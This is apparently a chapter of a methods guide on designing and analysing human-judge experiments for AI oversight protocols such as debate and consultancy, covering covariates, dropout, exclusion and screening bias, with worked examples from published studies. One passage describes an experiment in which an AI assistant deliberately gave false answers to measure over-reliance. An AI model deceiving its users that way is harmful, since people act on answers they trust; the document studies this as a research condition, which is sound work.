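The few human-AI studies that publish results both with and without covariates use weak ones. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), on people's responses to an AI lie detector, gives its main results with and without adjustment for four self-ratings. The main effect of the AI system's accuracy was not significant in either version. The self-ratings included people's motivation and how difficult they found the study, and the wording suggests that people answered after the task. If the AI system's behaviour affected those answers,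 adjusting for them could remove part of the effect or create a false one. Researchers should measure covariates before the judges know their condition.

In their first study, Recchia and colleagues fitted simple models and fuller ones that added scores on two reasoning tests, the topic, and differences between participants and between questions. The additions made little difference. For example, one coefficient measured how much more participants moved towards the AI system's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. It was 0.59 in the simple model and 0.60 in the fuller one.

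### Change scores

Researchers often subtract each judge's first score from the final one and compare the average changes. This is the same as covariance analysis with the slope fixed at 1. In the earlier example, the debate judges' average score rose from 69 to 76 percent and the control judges' fell from 71 to 70, so the difference in changes is 8 points. The adjusted estimate was 7.1 and the raw difference was 6. Under random assignment, all three methods give the right answer on average over many repetitions, but they differ in precision.

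Subtracting the pretest score from the final score assumes a slope of 1, which would be right if the pretest measured skill perfectly and debate helped everyone equally. A short test exaggerates the differences between judges, so subtracting the full pretest score corrects too much. When the two scores have equal variance, the variance of their difference (the change score) is 2(1 − ρ)σ_Y², where ρ is the correlation between the two scores and σ_Y² is the variance of the final score. This is lower than the variance of the final score only if ρ exceeds 0.5, and it is higher than the variance after covariance analysis unless ρ is 1.

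The table compares the methods in the example population, with 100 judges per condition and 24 questions in the main task.

| Analysis | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Final scores only | 1.9 |
| Change from a 24-question pretest | 1.8 |
| Change from a ten-question pretest | 2.4 |
| Covariance analysis, ten-question pretest | 1.7 |
| Covariance analysis, 24-question pretest | 1.6 |
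| Perfect knowledge of skill | 1.3 |

With the ten-question pretest, using change scores would give a less precise estimate than ignoring the pretest. Analysis of covariance still improves precision, because the slope it estimates for the pretest shrinks when the test is unreliable.

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues used a change score to test their third hypothesis. They converted the probability that each judge assigned to the correct answer into log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, and subtracted the value before the judge saw the AI system's answer from the value after the judge finished researching. Judges with AI-generated research suggestions improved by 1.00 on average, and judges without them improved by 1.17 (p = 0.09). When the researchers compared only the final log-odds, the averages were 1.15 and 1.31 (p = 0.13).

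The estimate hardly changed because the two groups had started at almost the same level, about 0.15 and 0.14. Precision also improved only slightly, with standard deviations falling from 0.51 to 0.46 in the group with suggestions and from 0.56 to 0.51 in the other. Covariance analysis would have estimated the slope from the data and, with 106 judges, would probably have done at least as well. Neither method could have shown a benefit in these data, since the group with suggestions had the lower average both times.

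*AI Cosmos* (2026) evaluated an AI tutor for people preparing for the bar examination in a three-group trial. Its main test was an analysis of covariance that adjusted final scores for a pretest of legal knowledge, and it also reported a comparison of raw gains. The trial studied learning rather than oversight, but oversight researchers could report their results in the same way.

### Assigning judges in blocks of similar skill

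Researchers who have the pretest scores before assignment can prevent an imbalance instead of correcting for it later. In a *blocked* design, they group judges with similar scores and randomize within each group. In the most extreme version, they rank the judges by score, pair adjacent ones, and flip a coin to decide which judge in each pair gets debate.

*Rerandomization and Regression Adjustment* (Li and Ding, 2019) treats blocking as a special case of *rerandomization*, in which researchers set a limit on how much the groups may differ, draw a random assignment, and redraw until one satisfies the limit. In the example population, a team might require the average pretest scores of the two groups to be within 1 point of each other. About 40 percent of random assignments would qualify, and keeping only those would give about nine tenths of the benefit of covariance analysis.

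With a strict limit on imbalance and a large sample, the estimate is almost exactly as precise as Lin's adjusted estimate. Most of the chance imbalance is already gone, so adjusting for the same pretest adds little. Li and Ding still advise doing both, because adjustment removes the remaining imbalance and the researchers may have other covariates by the time they analyse the results. Adjustment also gives a more accurate standard error. A team that balances the groups but ignores this in its analysis will usually overstate the uncertainty.

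Blocking requires scoring the pretest before the main task begins. This is easy with multiple-choice questions and a fixed panel, but awkward when workers arrive one at a time and expect to start immediately. If judges are blocked in pairs and one drops out, the other has nobody to be compared against, but covariance analysis can still use that judge's data.

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, plan a study in which 50 students will look for serious flaws in research manuscripts. Each student will first submit a review without help. The researchers will then randomly choose who receives AI feedback for a second look, treating the 18 undergraduates, 20 master's students and 12 doctoral students as separate blocks. They will also measure students' domain knowledge and statistical reasoning, but plan to adjust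 for baseline measures only as a check on the main result.

Degree level needs no marking, but it is probably a weaker predictor than the number of flaws each student finds in the first review. The researchers couldn't easily use that number to form blocks, because experts must first decide which criticisms are valid. They could still use it as a covariate afterwards, since every student will finish the first review before learning their condition.

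### Judges who work in both conditions

If each judge answers questions both with and without debate, researchers can compare that judge's scores in the two conditions. A judge who is 15 points better than average is that much better in both, so the difference cancels. Suppose 200 judges from the example population each answer 12 questions with debate and 12 without. If debate helps everyone equally, the standard error is 1.3 points, the same as if researchers knew each judge's skill exactly, and the judges don't have to take a pretest.

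Screening also adds little precision in such a design. In the two-turn debate study by Parrish and colleagues, judges answered questions both with and without arguments, so differences in their general accuracy largely canceled out in the comparison, no matter how the researchers had chosen the judges. Only differences in how much judges gain from debate remain. If those gains had a standard deviation of 10 points in the example above, the standard error would be 1.5 points instead of 1.3.

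The danger is *carry-over*, where working in one condition changes how a judge performs in the other. A judge who has watched two AI systems expose each other's errors may become more suspicious of a single consultant. Suppose judges score 70 percent if they never see a debate and 78 percent if they always see one. Judges who alternate also score 78 percent with debates, but they learn enough from them to score 73 percent without. Comparing the alternating judges' two scores would give an effect of 5 points, whereas introducing debate would raise accuracy by 8.

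Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate several effects that such a comparison mixes together:

- The *immediate effect* is what happens when a person receives help for the first time.
- The *habituation effect* is the difference between having had help all along and receiving it for the first time now.
- The *skilling effect* is the difference between losing help after a period of using it and never having had it.

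The immediate and habituation effects add up to the *global effect*, which compares always having help with never having it. In the invented example, the global effect is 8 points and the skilling effect is 3.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use. They also found that when researchers randomize help separately for each decision, the estimates are biased if people gradually come to trust the algorithm too much, stop paying attention to it, or learn when to trust it. Any of these changes could happen to an oversight judge over a few weeks.

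If half the judges start with debate and half start without it, general improvement from practice cancels out of the comparison, but carry-over that is stronger in one direction does not. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have help, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered times. This design can measure all four effects, but it divides the judges among more groups. For the global effect alone, they found that keeping each person in one condition can be more efficient. A pretest is then more valuable, because judges are no longer compared with themselves.

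### Judges and questions in one model

Averaging each judge's answers discards information about which questions were hard. A *mixed model* analyses every answer and allows for differences between both judges and questions:

score = average + effect of condition + judge's difference + question's difference + error

The researchers treat the differences between judges as draws from a bell curve and estimate its width, rather than estimating a separate fixed number for each judge. They do the same for questions. They can also add a pretest score to the model as another term. In the main mixed model that Recchia and colleagues fitted to data from their second study, the standard deviation on the log-odds scale was 0.85 for questions and only 0.29 for judges.

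A mixed model can exaggerate precision if it leaves out a way in which judges differ. Recchia and colleagues retested the change in log-odds with their mixed model. The estimated disadvantage of the research suggestions was 0.16, almost the same as the 0.17 from the change scores, but the p-value fell from 0.09 to 0.010. The mixed model's standard error was 0.060, while the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.09 for the comparison of change scores.

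The likely reason is that the mixed model let judges start at different levels but not improve by different amounts. It therefore treated the 48 changes from one judge as nearly independent evidence, although a judge who gained a lot on one question probably tended to gain on others. The simpler comparison is more trustworthy here because it counts each judge once. The researchers could fix the mixed model by adding a *random slope*, which lets improvement vary between judges.

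The covariates in that model, judges' relevant experience and their English, could not have helped much with this comparison either. Each covariate shifted a judge's predicted starting and final log-odds by the same amount, so it did not affect the predicted improvement. Refitting the model without them gave the same pattern of results.

The benefit of debate can vary between questions as well as between judges. Suppose all 200 judges in the example population answer the same 24 questions, and the benefit varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. For a claim about other questions of the same kind, this variation alone contributes a standard error of about 4 points, however many judges take part. Covariance analysis would reduce the total standard error only from about 4.5 to 4.4 points. Giving judges different questions from a bank of several hundred would reduce it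 far more than a better pretest would.

Mixed models need a lot of data to estimate so many kinds of variation. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues had only four questions per participant. Some of the full models failed to converge (the software found no stable solution), and others gave a *singular fit*, which usually means that the software estimated some source of variation as zero. For their second study, the researchers used simple comparisons of judges' averages as the primary analysis and the mixed model as a secondary one. When each judge works in one condition, a regression of judges' average scores on condition and pretest score is similarly robust.

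### Odds ratios and percentage points

Since each answer is either right or wrong, researchers often use *logistic regression* and report effects as odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Adjusting for skill changes the meaning of an odds ratio, even when the groups are perfectly balanced.

Suppose that without debate, half the judges are right 50 percent of the time and half are right 90 percent of the time. If debate triples every judge's odds of being right, the first group rises to 75 percent and the second to about 96 percent.

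| | Without debate | With debate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker judges | 50% | 75% | 3.0 |
| Stronger judges | 90% | 96.4% | 3.0 |
| All judges | 70% | 85.7% | 2.6 |

The odds ratio is 3.0 with adjustment for skill and 2.6 without it. Both are correct, but the adjusted ratio describes the change in odds for a judge of a given skill, and the unadjusted ratio describes the change for the whole group. The average gain is 15.7 percentage points in both analyses. A larger odds ratio after adjustment is therefore not evidence that the unadjusted analysis missed part of the effect.

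The difference is usually small when judges are similar. Jain and colleagues used a logistic model that allowed for differences between participants to compare unaided raters with raters who saw search results and quotations. The percentages they report, 67.3 and 73.3, imply a difference of 0.288 in log-odds, while the model gave 0.308, with a p-value of 0.023. Some of the gap could also come from participants who rated different numbers of sentences. (The p-value belongs to one of nine comparisons with the unaided group, and a strict correction for that would require a value below 0.006.)

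Researchers who want an effect in percentage points can still use a logistic model. They predict every judge's accuracy with debate and without it, average each set of predictions, and subtract one average from the other. A linear regression on each judge's percentage score gives an estimate on the same scale with less work.

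## How selection can bias the comparison between conditions

Random assignment makes a comparison fair only if researchers compare the groups as they were assigned. Screening judges before assignment does not bias the comparison, because those who pass are then divided at random, and neither condition gets better judges except by luck. The result may not apply to people who failed the test, however. Removing judges after assignment is riskier, because the condition may have influenced which judges are removed.

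### How dropout can look like a benefit

Suppose researchers assign 100 judges to a control condition and 100 to debate. In each group, 50 strong judges are right 80 percent of the time and 50 weak judges are right 60 percent of the time. Debate doesn't change any judge's accuracy, but the transcripts are long and many of the weak judges give up.

| Condition | Strong judges who finish | Weak judges who finish | Average accuracy of those who finish |
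|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | 50 | 70.0% |
| Debate | 45 | 20 | 73.8% |
| Control, if the task is dull | 20 | 45 | 66.2% |

Debate has no effect in this example, but comparing the first two rows suggests that it raises accuracy by 3.8 points. A larger study would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong number. If they had screened out the weak judges before assignment, both groups would have averaged 80 percent and the estimated effect would have been zero.

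In the last row, the control task is so dull that most of the strong judges leave. Each condition now loses 35 people, but the apparent benefit of debate doubles to 7.7 points. Equal dropout rates therefore don't make the comparison fair, since different kinds of people may have left each condition.

*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) cites evidence that many online experiments lose significantly more people from some conditions than from others. Oversight experiments are probably vulnerable to this, because reading a three-round debate takes much more effort than answering a question unaided.

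### Dropping people who fail a later check

Researchers can cause the same problem by excluding people who fail a check given after the treatment. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals. In 19 of them, researchers dropped or selected participants based on a post-treatment variable, and in 16 more they used one as a covariate.

Selecting participants by an answer they give after the treatment can badly distort a result. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that Donald Trump had named a Colorado judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Among all 1,182 people who answered, this lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who placed the judge close to their own political views, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The endorsement had made the judge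 look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after hearing of it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without it. An oversight study that kept only human judges who said they found the AI system's arguments clear could be biased in the same way.

Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, repeated a survey experiment on support for a nuclear strike. Participants read an article that described nuclear weapons as equally effective, moderately more effective or much more effective than conventional ones. The original researchers had dropped everyone who misreported the article's conclusion, but Aronow and colleagues kept them. In two of the conditions, similar shares of participants failed this check (6.4 and 7.5 percent), but after weighting to match the original sample, women made up 25 percent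 of those who failed in one condition and 64 percent in the other.

Dropping these people weakened the original finding. With everyone included, support for a nuclear strike was about as high when nuclear weapons had a moderate advantage as when they had a large one. Some readers mistook the moderate advantage for a large one, so the check removed them. Their misreading was part of how the article affected opinion. Likewise, a judge's misunderstanding of a debate may be evidence that debates are hard to follow, and dropping that judge would hide this drawback of the protocol.

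*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026) used a check of this kind. Participants answered questions about news videos in three rounds. Some had only the videos, some also had a helpful AI assistant, and some had an assistant that gave false answers in the last round. The researchers recruited 1,026 people and kept 917, excluding those who did not finish and those who failed the closing survey's attention check, an instruction to select "Somewhat agree".

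By then, participants had spent the whole task in their assigned condition. Those with a helpful assistant worked faster, so they may have reached the survey less tired, or they may have fallen into the habit of not reading closely. People careless enough to miss the check might also be more likely to believe a false answer. If so, excluding them made the deceptive assistant look less harmful than it was.

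Møller and colleagues do not say how many of the 109 exclusions came from each condition. The final sample had 312 people without AI, 304 with the helpful assistant and 301 with the deceptive one. If the groups started out equal in size, none lost many more people than the others, though they could still have lost different kinds of people.

The researchers also split their main results by whether someone had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. This split probably matters more than the attention check, because the assistant changed how much people watched. They had watched the relevant part for 75 percent of answers without AI but only about 45 percent with it. On long videos, the helpful assistant seemed to raise accuracy from 86 to 93 percent when people had watched and from 50 to 85 percent when they had not. But without AI, most people who hadn't watched were guessing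 or relying on memory, whereas with AI this group included many people who would otherwise have watched.

Weighting these figures by how often people watched gives overall accuracy of roughly 76 percent without AI and 88 percent with the helpful assistant. This gain of about 12 points is a fairer estimate because it doesn't depend on what people chose to do after assignment. Møller and colleagues' regression also compares the conditions without this split, and it too shows a benefit mainly for long videos.

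### Selecting one condition's judges more strictly

A comparison can also be unfair because researchers chose the judges for one condition more carefully than for the other. This happened in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), which tested debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19. The researchers surveyed 650 people on Prolific and chose 68, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. All 68 judged claims in consultancy first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for debate, using performance measures that favoured "thoughtful engagement" and well-expressed reasoning.

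Each protocol produced 448 usable sessions, in which judges called a claim true or false before and after three rounds of AI arguments. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. The headline result, debate's 10-point lead in final accuracy, compares debate sessions from the 51 selected judges with consultancy sessions from all 68, so only the consultancy results include the 17 people whom the researchers considered less suitable. The comparisons by prior belief, by confidence and by how often judges abandoned a correct answer have the same problem. Rahman and colleagues do not report a comparison limited to the 51 judges who took part in both protocols.

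By a rough estimate from the published numbers, unequal selection could account for part of debate's lead but is unlikely to account for all of it. If every judge completed the same number of consultancy sessions, the 17 supplied a quarter of them. Suppose the 17 were right half the time, as a judge who always believed the consultant would be. Then the other 51 scored about 63 percent in consultancy, and debate's lead shrinks from 10 points to 7. The lead would disappear only if the 17 were right less than 30 percent of the time.

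Judges' first answers don't establish whether selection biased the comparison. Before seeing any arguments, judges were 1.8 points more accurate in the debate sessions than in the consultancy sessions, and subtracting this difference leaves debate about 8 points ahead. But first answers measure what people already believed about COVID-19, while the researchers selected judges for engagement and reasoning, which would matter mostly once the arguments began.

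The paper also fits mixed models, which help because they give weight to comparisons of the same judge across conditions, for the 51 judges. But these models assume that judges' skill is unrelated to the condition they worked in, and selecting the better judges for debate makes that assumption doubtful.

Limiting the analysis to the 51 selected judges would improve the comparison but could introduce a smaller bias in the opposite direction. If the researchers picked people partly because their consultancy sessions had gone well, some of those sessions went well by luck, and their scores would overstate how well consultancy works. The two analyses together would give a range for the effect of selection. Neither would remove the effect of practice, since every judge had done consultancy before seeing a debate. Selecting the judges before randomizing which protocol each used first would have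 avoided most of these problems.

The rise from 63.2 to 70.1 percent within the debate sessions is more reliable, because it compares the same judges on the same claims. However, it applies only to the selected judges, and it can't show how they would have done with consultancy.

### Choosing judges who do well with the protocol

Researchers sometimes test candidates on the protocol itself, for example by having them judge practice debates and keeping the highest scorers. They will include people with good general judgment, people whom debate helps more than most, and people who were lucky.

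Suppose every judge in a pool is right 70 percent of the time unaided. Debate raises half of them to 80 percent and does nothing for the rest, so the average benefit is 5 percentage points. The researchers give everyone a 24-question test with debate and keep those who get at least 19 right. About 66 percent of the judges who benefit will pass, compared with 23 percent of the others. Judges who benefit then make up 74 percent of the panel, and the average benefit in the panel is 7.4 points. With a test of unaided skill, both groups would pass at the same rate and the average benefit would stay at 5 points.

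If the researchers then randomly assign the panel to conditions and collect new answers, 7.4 points is a correct estimate for those judges but not for the pool. Reusing the test answers as data would be a worse mistake, because the people who passed averaged 84 percent on the test partly by luck. Comparing that score with 70 percent unaided would suggest a benefit of 14 points.

Parrish and colleagues chose judges partly this way. This would tend to favour debate, so it is unlikely to explain why they found no benefit from debate.

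### Remedies and their limits

The simplest protection is to finish all screening before assigning anyone to a condition. Aronow and colleagues confirm that dropping people who fail a check given before the treatment leaves the comparison fair for those who remain. Researchers can also delay assignment until after the tutorial and a practice question, so that people who quit early leave before they have a condition.

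Questions asked before a treatment can change how people respond to it, a risk that Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. For example, a pretest full of subtly wrong AI answers might make judges more suspicious of a consultant. Both groups would take the pretest, so the comparison would still be fair, but the treatment's effect might differ from its effect on judges who had not taken the pretest. Giving the pretest several days earlier should reduce this problem, though some candidates won't come back.

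The safest analysis counts all judges in the condition they were assigned to, even if they ignored the protocol or later failed a check. This *intention-to-treat* analysis estimates the effect of giving people the protocol, which may be smaller than the effect on those who use it properly. If debate adds 8 points for judges who read it and nothing for the one in ten who don't, the estimate will be 7.2 points. An organisation deciding whether to introduce debate would probably want the smaller number, because its own staff won't read every transcript either.

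Researchers should also write down any exclusion rules before they see the data, so that they can't choose the rule that gives the best result. But a rule fixed in advance can still be biased. Recchia and colleagues excluded people in their first study who averaged less than two minutes per question. Half the participants had arguments to read first, so an equally careless person might have been kept in that condition and excluded from the other.

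Reporting results with and without exclusions shows how much the results depend on the exclusion rule, provided that the excluded people answered the questions. Comparing the remaining groups on age, education or pretest score can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, as Montgomery and colleagues explain, because the groups may differ in something nobody measured. Adjusting for pretest scores corrects some of the imbalance in skill, but not all of it, because a short test measures skill poorly.

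None of this recovers the answers of judges who quit. Researchers can offer a random sample of them more money to finish and, if most accept, use their answers to estimate the others'. Otherwise they can calculate *bounds*, the lowest and highest effects compatible with the data. In the first two rows of the table, 35 debate judges are missing. The debate group would average 48 percent if they had all scored zero and 83 percent if they had all scored 100. The control group averages 70 percent, so the effect is between −22 and +13 points.

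A method that Aronow and colleagues extend to several conditions gives a narrower range for the judges who would finish in either condition. Everyone finished in the control group, so the 65 who finished debate are these judges. In the control group, 65 of the 100 judges would also have finished debate, but nobody knows which ones. Removing the 35 highest control scores leaves an average of 64.6 percent, and removing the 35 lowest leaves 75.4 percent. The effect is therefore between −1.5 and +9.2 points, a range that includes the true value of zero. The range widens quickly as more people drop out. If half the judges left each condition, there might be nobody who would finish in both, and the method would give no information about the effect. In the nuclear survey, the ranges for the three conditions overlapped, so the method could not fully separate their effects.

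Worst-case bounds are more useful when few people are missing and the effect is large. If the exclusions in the video study removed about 11 percent of participants from each condition, the helpful assistant's 12-point gain on long videos could shrink to almost nothing. This worst case assumes that everyone excluded from the control group would have answered perfectly and everyone excluded from the AI group would have got everything wrong. The deceptive assistant lowered accuracy on long videos by roughly 35 points in the last round, and even the least favourable assumptions would leave a loss of about 20 points.

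## Whether results from screened judges hold for unscreened overseers

Researchers who screen judges before assigning them to conditions get a fair estimate of how much the protocol helps people who pass the test. The people who will oversee deployed AI systems may include many who would have failed it. The estimate applies to them only if the protocol's benefit does not vary with whatever the test selects for.

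### How far a cut-off can move the result

Let τ be a person's benefit from the protocol, and let D be 1 for people who pass the test and 0 for people who fail. If the target population is the whole pool of candidates, the researchers want the average of τ over everyone, E[τ]. A screened study estimates E[τ | D = 1] instead. The gap between the two is:

E[τ | D = 1] − E[τ] = Cov(τ, D) / P(D = 1)

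The covariance is zero if everyone benefits equally, or if people benefit by different amounts for reasons unrelated to passing the test.

If the benefit changes linearly with skill, the average benefit for screened judges differs from the average for all candidates by the slope times the rise in average skill. In the example population, admitting the top half of candidates on a 24-question test raises average true accuracy from 70 to about 76 percent. Suppose the protocol adds 10 points on average across all candidates, but 0.5 points less for each extra point of skill. The screened judges will then gain an average of 10 − 0.5 × 6, or 7 points, while the rejected candidates would have gained 13. If the benefit instead rises by 0.5 points for each extra point of skill, the screened judges will gain 13 points and the rejected candidates would have gained 7.

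Stricter screening makes the gap larger. If the study admitted only the top tenth of candidates, their average true accuracy would be about 83 percent, and the study would find either 3.5 points or 16.5 points. A less reliable test makes the gap smaller because more weak judges pass by luck.

The benefit may also rise sharply at some level of skill, as Irving and Askell suspected for debate. If debate added 20 points for judges above 70 percent and nothing for the rest, the average benefit would still be about 10 points. Judges in the top half on the 24-question test would gain about 15 points, and those in the bottom half about 5.

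### Who gains from AI help in judging tasks

Most of the evidence on the slope comes from medicine. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. AI advice improved performance more for non-experts in six studies and more for experts in two. In another nine, both groups improved by similar amounts. The studies usually defined experts by experience or training, which is closer to a platform filter than to a screening test.

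A finding that two groups benefited similarly is weak, because comparing their gains takes many more people than measuring the average gain. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared 42 intermediate and senior physicians and found no significant difference in how much the two groups benefited (p = 0.10). The paper warns that this is not evidence of equal benefit. It also excluded junior physicians, so it could not measure their gains.

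Yu and colleagues found that radiologists' gains from AI predictions varied, and that unaided accuracy did not reliably predict them. They split 136 radiologists at the median gain, after shrinking each person's estimate to allow for luck. With AI predictions, the upper half improved by 0.47 points on the 100-point error scale and the lower half got worse by 0.36. But when they split the radiologists by experience, specialty and familiarity with AI tools, the two groups gained 0.07 and 0.09 points. Selecting radiologists on those characteristics would therefore have left the average effect almost unchanged.

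There is a simple reason to expect weaker judges to gain more from advice. A judge who is wrong can gain by accepting correct advice, whereas a judge who is right can only lose by accepting wrong advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, built a model on this idea and applied it to ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on medical images, online reviews, fake videos, news headlines and criminal rearrest. Their formula implies that a judge's gain is:

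(1 − p) × a × h − p × (1 − a) × f

Here p is the judge's unaided accuracy and a is the AI system's accuracy. When the judge and the AI disagree, the judge accepts correct advice with probability h and wrong advice with probability f. On average across the datasets, the AI was right 77 percent of the time, and people accepted 34 percent of the correct advice they disagreed with and 20 percent of the wrong advice.

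With these averages, a judge who is right 60 percent of the time gains 7.7 points, one who is right 80 percent gains 1.6, and judges above 85 percent lose accuracy. The benefit falls by about 0.3 points for each added point of skill, so a study of the top half of the example population would find a gain of about 2.8 points instead of 4.6. The calculation assumes that people and AI make their mistakes independently and that judges of different skill accept advice at the same rates. The second assumption has some support, since Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between strong and weak performers in how they used advice.

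They also compared AI advice with an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person decides when the two disagree. For datasets in which the same people had judged with and without advice, they ranked those people by unaided accuracy and divided them into thirds. The table shows by how many percentage points the separate arrangement was more accurate than AI advice.

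| Dataset | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, 109 dermatologists | −0.1 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Colonoscopy, 11 non-experts | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Colonoscopy, 10 experts | 4.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Fake videos | 8.4 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Criminal rearrest | 11.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| **All** | **8.0** | **3.2** | **1.9** |

A study that admitted only the highest third would have reported an advantage of about 2 points, less than half the average over all three groups. In the first row, the same study would have overstated the average advantage.

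The first row may be misleading because the 109 dermatologists judged about 14 images each, so luck strongly affected their ranking. The separate arrangement reuses the unaided answers that researchers used to rank people, so it looks better than it should for anyone who was lucky. This bias could help explain the dermatologists' results, but it can't explain those for fake videos and rearrest, where the pattern is reversed.

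Results from fact-checking, a task closer to oversight, are similar. In the study by Jain and colleagues, raters improved with practice until search results and quotations no longer helped them, and the more leading kinds of help then made them less accurate. People who were skilled from the start might respond differently.

Some evidence suggests the opposite, though it comes mostly from tasks other than judging. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports that students with stronger prior knowledge were more likely to question an AI assistant critically and tended to benefit more. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT lowered the mathematics scores of 349 Korean undergraduates, and the scores of the least able students fell most. That experiment used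 GPT-3.5, which was much worse at mathematics than current models.

The same review describes a study of 732 Prolific users who guessed people's ages from photographs with AI assistance. Whether the assistance helped or hurt them depended on how well they knew their own ability, and low-skilled people who judged their ability accurately benefited most. Screening for this self-knowledge might therefore select people who benefit more than average, even where screening for skill selects people who benefit less.

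Experiments with AI judges suggest that the effect of screening on debate also depends on what judges are screened for. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested an AI critic on code and logic problems. Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. Screening for skill would reduce the benefit of debate by bringing judges closer to the critic's level, while screening for the habit of checking would increase it. Human judges may not follow this pattern, since Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's answers but not those of weaker AI models.

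Skill can also affect how often people use the help they are offered. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, the fifth of agents with the lowest customer ratings used an AI tool 39.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.3 percent for the highest-rated fifth. An oversight experiment that makes every judge read the debate would not show this kind of difference, and skilled reviewers who could skip the debate at work might gain less from it than the experiment suggested.

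On balance, I'd expect the slope to be flat or negative when the AI system is usually right.

 A screened study would then tend to understate the benefit for unscreened overseers, though probably by less than in the opening example.

### Ceilings and over-reliance

Skilled judges may gain less because they have less room to improve. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, physicians chose stroke treatments with and without a language model's support. With support, junior specialists improved from 67 to 83 percent correct and non-specialists from 60 to 85. Expert specialists improved too, but not significantly, which the paper attributes to their high starting level.

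The randomized experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) shows how a degree requirement could change a study's result. Part of the task was to find the root cause of a problem. Without AI, 49.5 percent of less educated participants and 64.7 percent of more educated ones found it. With AI, 84.1 and 88.1 percent did. A study restricted to the more educated group would have reported a gain of 23 percentage points and missed the 35-point gain in the other group.

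The two groups' gains look more alike when measured in odds, which AI multiplied by about 5.4 for the less educated and 4.0 for the more educated. If a protocol multiplied everyone's odds by the same amount, researchers could use the odds ratio from a screened study to predict how many points weaker judges would gain. For example, a protocol that doubles the odds of a correct answer adds about 12 points in the whole example population and about 10 in its top half. But a screened study has no data on judges below the cut-off, so researchers can't use it to check whether the ratio is the same for them.

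Over-reliance can also make judges' gains from AI help fall steeply as their unaided accuracy rises. If an AI system is right 75 percent of the time and judges accept all its answers, a judge who would score 60 percent alone gains 15 points and one who would score 90 percent loses 15. Neither judge catches any of the AI's mistakes, so the weaker judge's gain is not evidence of successful oversight.

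Weaker judges may do much worse than stronger ones when the AI is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly and very experienced readers 82.3 percent. With wrong suggestions, the figures fell to 19.8 and 45.5 percent. A screening test that showed only correct suggestions would hardly have separated the two groups.

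Screening can therefore make a protocol look better or worse, depending on how often the AI system is wrong. The gains and losses in this table are invented.

| Judges | Change when AI is right | Change when AI is wrong | Average if AI is wrong 10% of the time | Average if AI is wrong 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | +20 | −30 | +15.0 | −5.0 |
| Stronger | +8 | −10 | +6.2 | −1.0 |

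A study of stronger judges understates the benefit of the AI's help if the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, and understates the harm if the AI is wrong half the time, as in most consultancy experiments. Reporting results separately for right and wrong AI answers lets readers calculate the average effect for the error rate they expect.

### InstructGPT's unscreened labelers

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, includes an early direct comparison of screened and unscreened workers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI to write example answers and rank the model's outputs.

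The screening test had four parts. In the first two, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked outputs, and were scored on how often they agreed with the researchers' labels. In the third, they wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7. In the fourth, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers aimed for 75 percent agreement on each of the first two parts and a rating of 6 on the third, but these were soft cut-offs, and the final choice was subjective.

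"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" compared its screened labelers with a second group hired from the same vendors without the screening test. These "held-out" labelers evaluated the models but produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened labelers. They also agreed with one another more often, 77.3 percent of the time compared with 72.6 percent for the screened group, a difference larger than the stated margins of about 1.5 points.

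The screening evidently wasn't necessary to reach the main conclusion, but the preference for InstructGPT was so strong that moderate differences between labelers could hardly have reversed it. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 percent of direct comparisons. When an oversight protocol adds 5 or 10 points of accuracy, differences between judges could reverse the result much more easily.

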